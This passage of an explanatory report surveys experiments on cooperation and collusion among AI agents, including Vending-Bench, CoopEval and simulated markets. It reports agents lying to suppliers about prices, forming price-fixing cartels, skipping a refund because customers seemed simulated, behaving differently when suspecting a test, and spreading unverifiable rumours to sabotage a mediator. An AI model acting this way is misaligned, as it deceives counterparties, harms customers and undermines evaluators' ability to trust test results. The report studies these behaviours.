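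In the September round, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the models formed no cartels, but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had deliberately made the number up. While running a machine alone, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested and not received. The new supplier matched the false price.

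### Who gains from a price floor

To see what was at stake in the $2.15 agreement, suppose for simplicity that 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between the three machines if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Daily profit of each seller | Customers' total bill |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $193.50 |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | $57.60 for the cheapest, nothing for the others | $192.60 |
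| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $192.60 |
| All charge $1.60 after a price war | $3.00 | $144.00 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting the others by a cent almost triples a seller's profit for a day. If the others match the new price, as Opus 5 did, the cheat loses only 30 cents a day from then on, so matching does not deter cheating. A price war costs the cheat $16.50 a day, which wipes out its $38.10 gain by the third day, so Opus 4.8's threats of a price war could hold a cartel together.

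Customers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate, because a price war saves them $49.50 a day, the same amount the three sellers lose. Like the suppliers' price agreement in the first section, the price floor benefits the parties who negotiated it at the expense of customers, who had no part in the talks. The broken truce itself saved customers only 90 cents, so their benefit depends on the price war that follows.

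Cartels did not reliably help the agents that organised them. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its arena games and finished last. An agent that stays out of a cartel can profit by charging slightly less than its members to win customers. Andon Labs did not report a version of the arena without email, so the games alone can't show how much communication raised prices. The double-auction experiment is better evidence of that.

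### Simulated and real markets

One objection to the vending-machine results is that the agents were following instructions that made profit the only goal. Management never enforced any rules, and no real customer lost money. An agent might behave better in a real shop, where its owner could face lawsuits and fines.

The instructions alone can't explain the collusion, because models given similar instructions behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel and Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion, while Opus 5 colluded in every game. Many companies would give an agent a profit target without thinking to forbid price-fixing, so the arena is a reasonable test of what agents do when nobody has set limits. It doesn't show how well they would obey an explicit ban.

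Models that recognise a simulation may behave worse or better than they would in a real market. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it suspected that the simulation would penalise it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and missed out on wholesale prices.

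Tests in other settings may not predict how an agent competes either. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) described Opus 5 as Anthropic's most aligned model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 deceived less than the company's other recent models. The arena results, which included invented quotes and broken truces, came five days later. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that people can tell a video game from reality but that nobody has established whether models can reliably do the same.

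Experiments with real businesses have so far provided little evidence about cartels. According to *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines run by agents by that month, but they were in different companies' offices and did not compete for the same customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One sells funeral programmes and has made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177. These businesses sell such different things that they have no common price to fix.

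The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where ordinary pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted the software, but not when only one did. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices, because the stations did not disclose it.

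## Contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play

The vending-machine agents' $2.15 price agreement failed because an agent could profit by breaking it. Agreements that would benefit everyone can fail for the same reason. A change in the rules can prevent this by making cooperation each agent's most profitable choice, even if the agents remain as selfish as before.

### Four ways to change the game

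In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 2 to the cooperator:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation the better choice. Each agent has a reason to sign, because without the contract both would defect and get 1.

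A mediator is a third party that can make an agent's move for it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives. If the other agent delegates, an agent that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the mediator defects too. This works even if the agents can't pay each other.

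Repetition replaces the payment with the threat of losing future cooperation. Suppose each round has a probability δ of leading to another, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout yields an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start yields 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least one half. If δ is 80%, the game lasts five rounds on average, so the expected total is 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

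The threat fails if the agents know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Reputation extends the threat to new partners who can see an agent's record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which the giver loses *c* by helping, the receiver gains *b*, and no two agents meet twice. They prove that selfish agents never help if only the giver and receiver see what happened. If everyone can see it, or if receivers report it truthfully, cooperation can last, provided agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the current one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent loses 1 by cooperating and the other gains 2, so the threshold is again one half.

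Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, although reputation and repeated play require that another round be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that the other refuses to sign.

### How language models responded

Although the mechanisms are equally capable in theory, they had very different effects on language models. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in their CoopEval benchmark: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

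Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In a smaller version of the earlier public goods game, three players have 1 point each and the pool grows by half.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

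For contracts and mediation, each model proposed a design, and the players chose one by approval voting. For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what happened in the last three rounds. In the table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
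|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partners only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. Contracts worked best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, and repetition worked best in the trust game. Mediation was less effective partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

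Contracts also moved points between players. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Claude's result is very uncertain, but it illustrates how a contract can raise the players' total and still leave one of them worse off.

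Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed every round, even though the models could see their new partners' records. In this reputation setting, models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

Showing the models information about a partner's earlier partners lowered the average from 32% to 23%. In theory, this information should help, because it distinguishes agents that cheat from agents that punish cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of future rounds from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff under the simpler reputation system from 1.54 to 1.32, whereas theory predicts an increase.

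Agents may find spoken judgements easier to use than long records. Zhu and colleagues let agents comment publicly on each other's behaviour in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without this gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped others, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time although it could expect nothing in return. Gossip made the agents more cooperative, and they gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Models with stronger reasoning tended to help when a good reputation made helping worthwhile and to refuse otherwise, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models defect in one-off games.

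### Selection and stated reasons

The last column of the CoopEval table comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models earn the most. The six models started with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the better earners grew over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the average to nearly 100%, because models that cooperated with each other earned more than those that did not.

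The simulation only changed the mix of existing models. A new model trained under these rules might find ways around them.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. Even when models cooperated, their reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and the best reply to what others would do. Under repetition and reputation, it also covered how to influence other players and whether to trust them. With changing partners, 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. Concern about inequality hardly ever appeared. Written reasoning may not show what drives a choice, but here it matches the behaviour, since most of these models defected whenever the rules rewarded defection.

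### Signalling with low bids

Agents can also cooperate without contracts or conversation, by using their moves as signals. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, they both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

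In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first got the smaller share but earned 0.57, slightly more than before. It kept its bid at 0.1 to show commitment and invite the other to match it. Over successive runs, the agents settled close to the highest joint payoff, even though an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could cheat by bidding 0.35 and earn about 1.2.

This plan came from the agents' instructions, which explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. When Yao and colleagues told agents to think only about the current round, the agents played the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise total earnings over many rounds, but given no such advice, changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. The study therefore shows that the agents could carry out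 a plan to keep bids low, but not that they would invent one.

The agents enforced cooperation in a second game, in which two firms chose how much to produce. Both began with the equilibrium output of 5 and reached 3.75, the most profitable joint choice, by the fifth round. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.6, the other produced 5 in response. It returned to 3.75 once the first firm cut its output to 2.5. Cooperation broke down near the end, when one output rose to 4.5 in the ninth round and another to 5.25 in the tenth.

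In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk to each other cooperated about 90% of the time through 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They had not been told when the game would end, so cooperating could be the selfish choice. Fully rational players who knew which round was last would have defected from the start.

### Contracts and mediators in richer settings

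In CoopEval, a contract only has to set payments for a few possible moves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, and one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. Without contracts, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

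The researchers then let agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreed terms into code, which made the payments automatically. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each agent needed chips from the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language.

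Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both agents to finish. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they needed, and often said that the contract made those trades unnecessary.

On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised that agent's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the score of the other, stronger agent. The contracts increased the combined score without giving the stronger agent a selfish reason to sign. It could have asked for points in return, and in a version where agents could trade points, stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal.

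Contracts did less well in a market with many agents. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and bartered with its neighbours for the other two. Agents could cheat by taking the goods they were offered and delivering nothing. From round 51 of 200, the researchers added programs that always cheated, eventually 16 in total.

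| Rule added to free communication | Total utility of an average honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Agents pay a fee to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

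Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They rejected or ignored 30% of proposed contracts and broke 21% of those that came due. Contracts also had less to add than in CoopEval, because repeated play already gave agents much of their incentive to cooperate. They dealt with the same neighbours for up to 200 rounds and could see how each had behaved.

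Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. When they repeated the mediator condition with cheats that followed a clumsy plan, honest agents scored 1,773, or 14% more than in the original run. The new cheats may have helped the market by accident, or results may vary that much between runs. The paper's explanation for the last row, that agents left the cost of punishment to others, is also incomplete. If agents had only ignored the option to punish, the result should have been close to 1,209. It was 43% lower, and the gap appeared before any cheats arrived.

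The most effective attack on the mediator made honest agents suspicious of trading with each other. This worked because a mediator can guarantee that both sides deliver but cannot make suspicious agents trade. Hostile agents spread rumours that combined real trades with accusations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent large numbers of bait offers. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% over 50 rounds, and their utility over the whole run fell by 13.3%.

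### Enforcement and hidden actions

In CoopEval and the simulated market, the program that ran the game collected every payment. Real agents would need a court, a payment platform or code that holds a deposit to enforce payment, and that enforcer would have to identify defectors. Suppose the enforcer penalises a defector with probability *q* and a cooperator, by mistake, with probability *f*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of *p*, paid to the other agent, makes cooperation the better choice only if (*q* − *f*)*p* is more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the enforcer catches 80% of defectors and wrongly penalises 20% of cooperators. If it catches only 60% of defectors at the same error rate, the penalty must be more than 2.5, and the defector must be able to afford it.

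Hidden actions weaken retaliation in a similar way. If an agent notices its partner's defection with probability *q*, the chance of another round must be at least 1/(1 + *q*) for retaliation to deter defection. If the agent notices only half of all defections instead of all of them, the required chance rises from one half to two-thirds.

In Yao and colleagues' games with more than two agents, cooperation failed when the agents saw only the total of everyone's moves. The researchers consider the failure irrational, because an agent's profit depends only on its own move and the total. But the agents could not tell from the total who had cheated. They also did not know how many rivals they had, so they could not work out their own shares of the cooperative output.

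A mediator avoids the detection problem because it makes the moves itself, but the agents must give it control over their goods or accounts and trust its design. It should not cooperate on behalf of an agent that delegates alone, because the other agent could then defect and get a payoff of 3. In CoopEval, delegating to the mediators that the models proposed was a Nash equilibrium 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and less often in the other two games. Voting on the proposals helped because the players needed only one good one.

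A mediator that proposes deals also needs to know what the parties want. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compares direct negotiation with a mediator's proposals in 30 simulated markets. With full information about the agents' values, the mediator came close to the highest possible total gain. With little or only rough information, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers. But in direct negotiation, all four models got worse results with full information than with rough information. Agents may therefore do best to reveal their values only to a mediator, if they can trust it to keep those values private.

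Agents also have to trust the mediator's motives. *The power of mediators* (2025) proves that, in a class of games with diminishing returns, even a malicious mediator cannot reduce total welfare at equilibrium below half of the best possible. That still allows a loss of up to half, and some other games have no such lower bound.

Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen. Ng and Shen cite a proof that, with such incomplete contracts, no mechanism can bring selfish agents all the way to the best possible total welfare. Agents that also care about others' welfare can reach it. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, prompting or training models to be more considerate helps only when their providers and users choose to do it. A firm whose agent competes with selfish ones may prefer not to make its own more considerate.

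### The same tools in a cartel

Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could also use these mechanisms to collude. The two component suppliers from the first section face the same payoffs as the agents above, in units of $10,000. If they sign a contract that requires a supplier to pay the other $20,000 for undercutting it, keeping prices high becomes the best choice for both.

A court would normally refuse to enforce such a contract, but the suppliers could instead delegate their prices to a shared service that charges the high price if both use it and the low price if only one does. If they expect to go on competing in the same market, the threat of a price war may be enough to keep prices high.

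In the bidding game, the agents' gain from cooperation came entirely from the network's operator. When both agents bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, the operator receives 0.2 instead of 1, so the agents together gain the 0.8 that it loses.

Principals who hire the same agent can coordinate their contracts to keep nearly all of the gain from its work. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) studies the case where each principal can make its payment depend on the others' results. By coordinating, they can get the agent to take the action with the highest total welfare while paying it only a tiny fraction of that welfare.

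Anyone who wants to prevent a cartel can use the thresholds to make cooperation harder to sustain. An auctioneer could publish only the total of the bids, so that bidders can't see who broke the agreement, or change the bidders from one auction to the next. Both changes made language models less cooperative in the experiments. The same measures would also make it harder for honest traders to identify a cheat.
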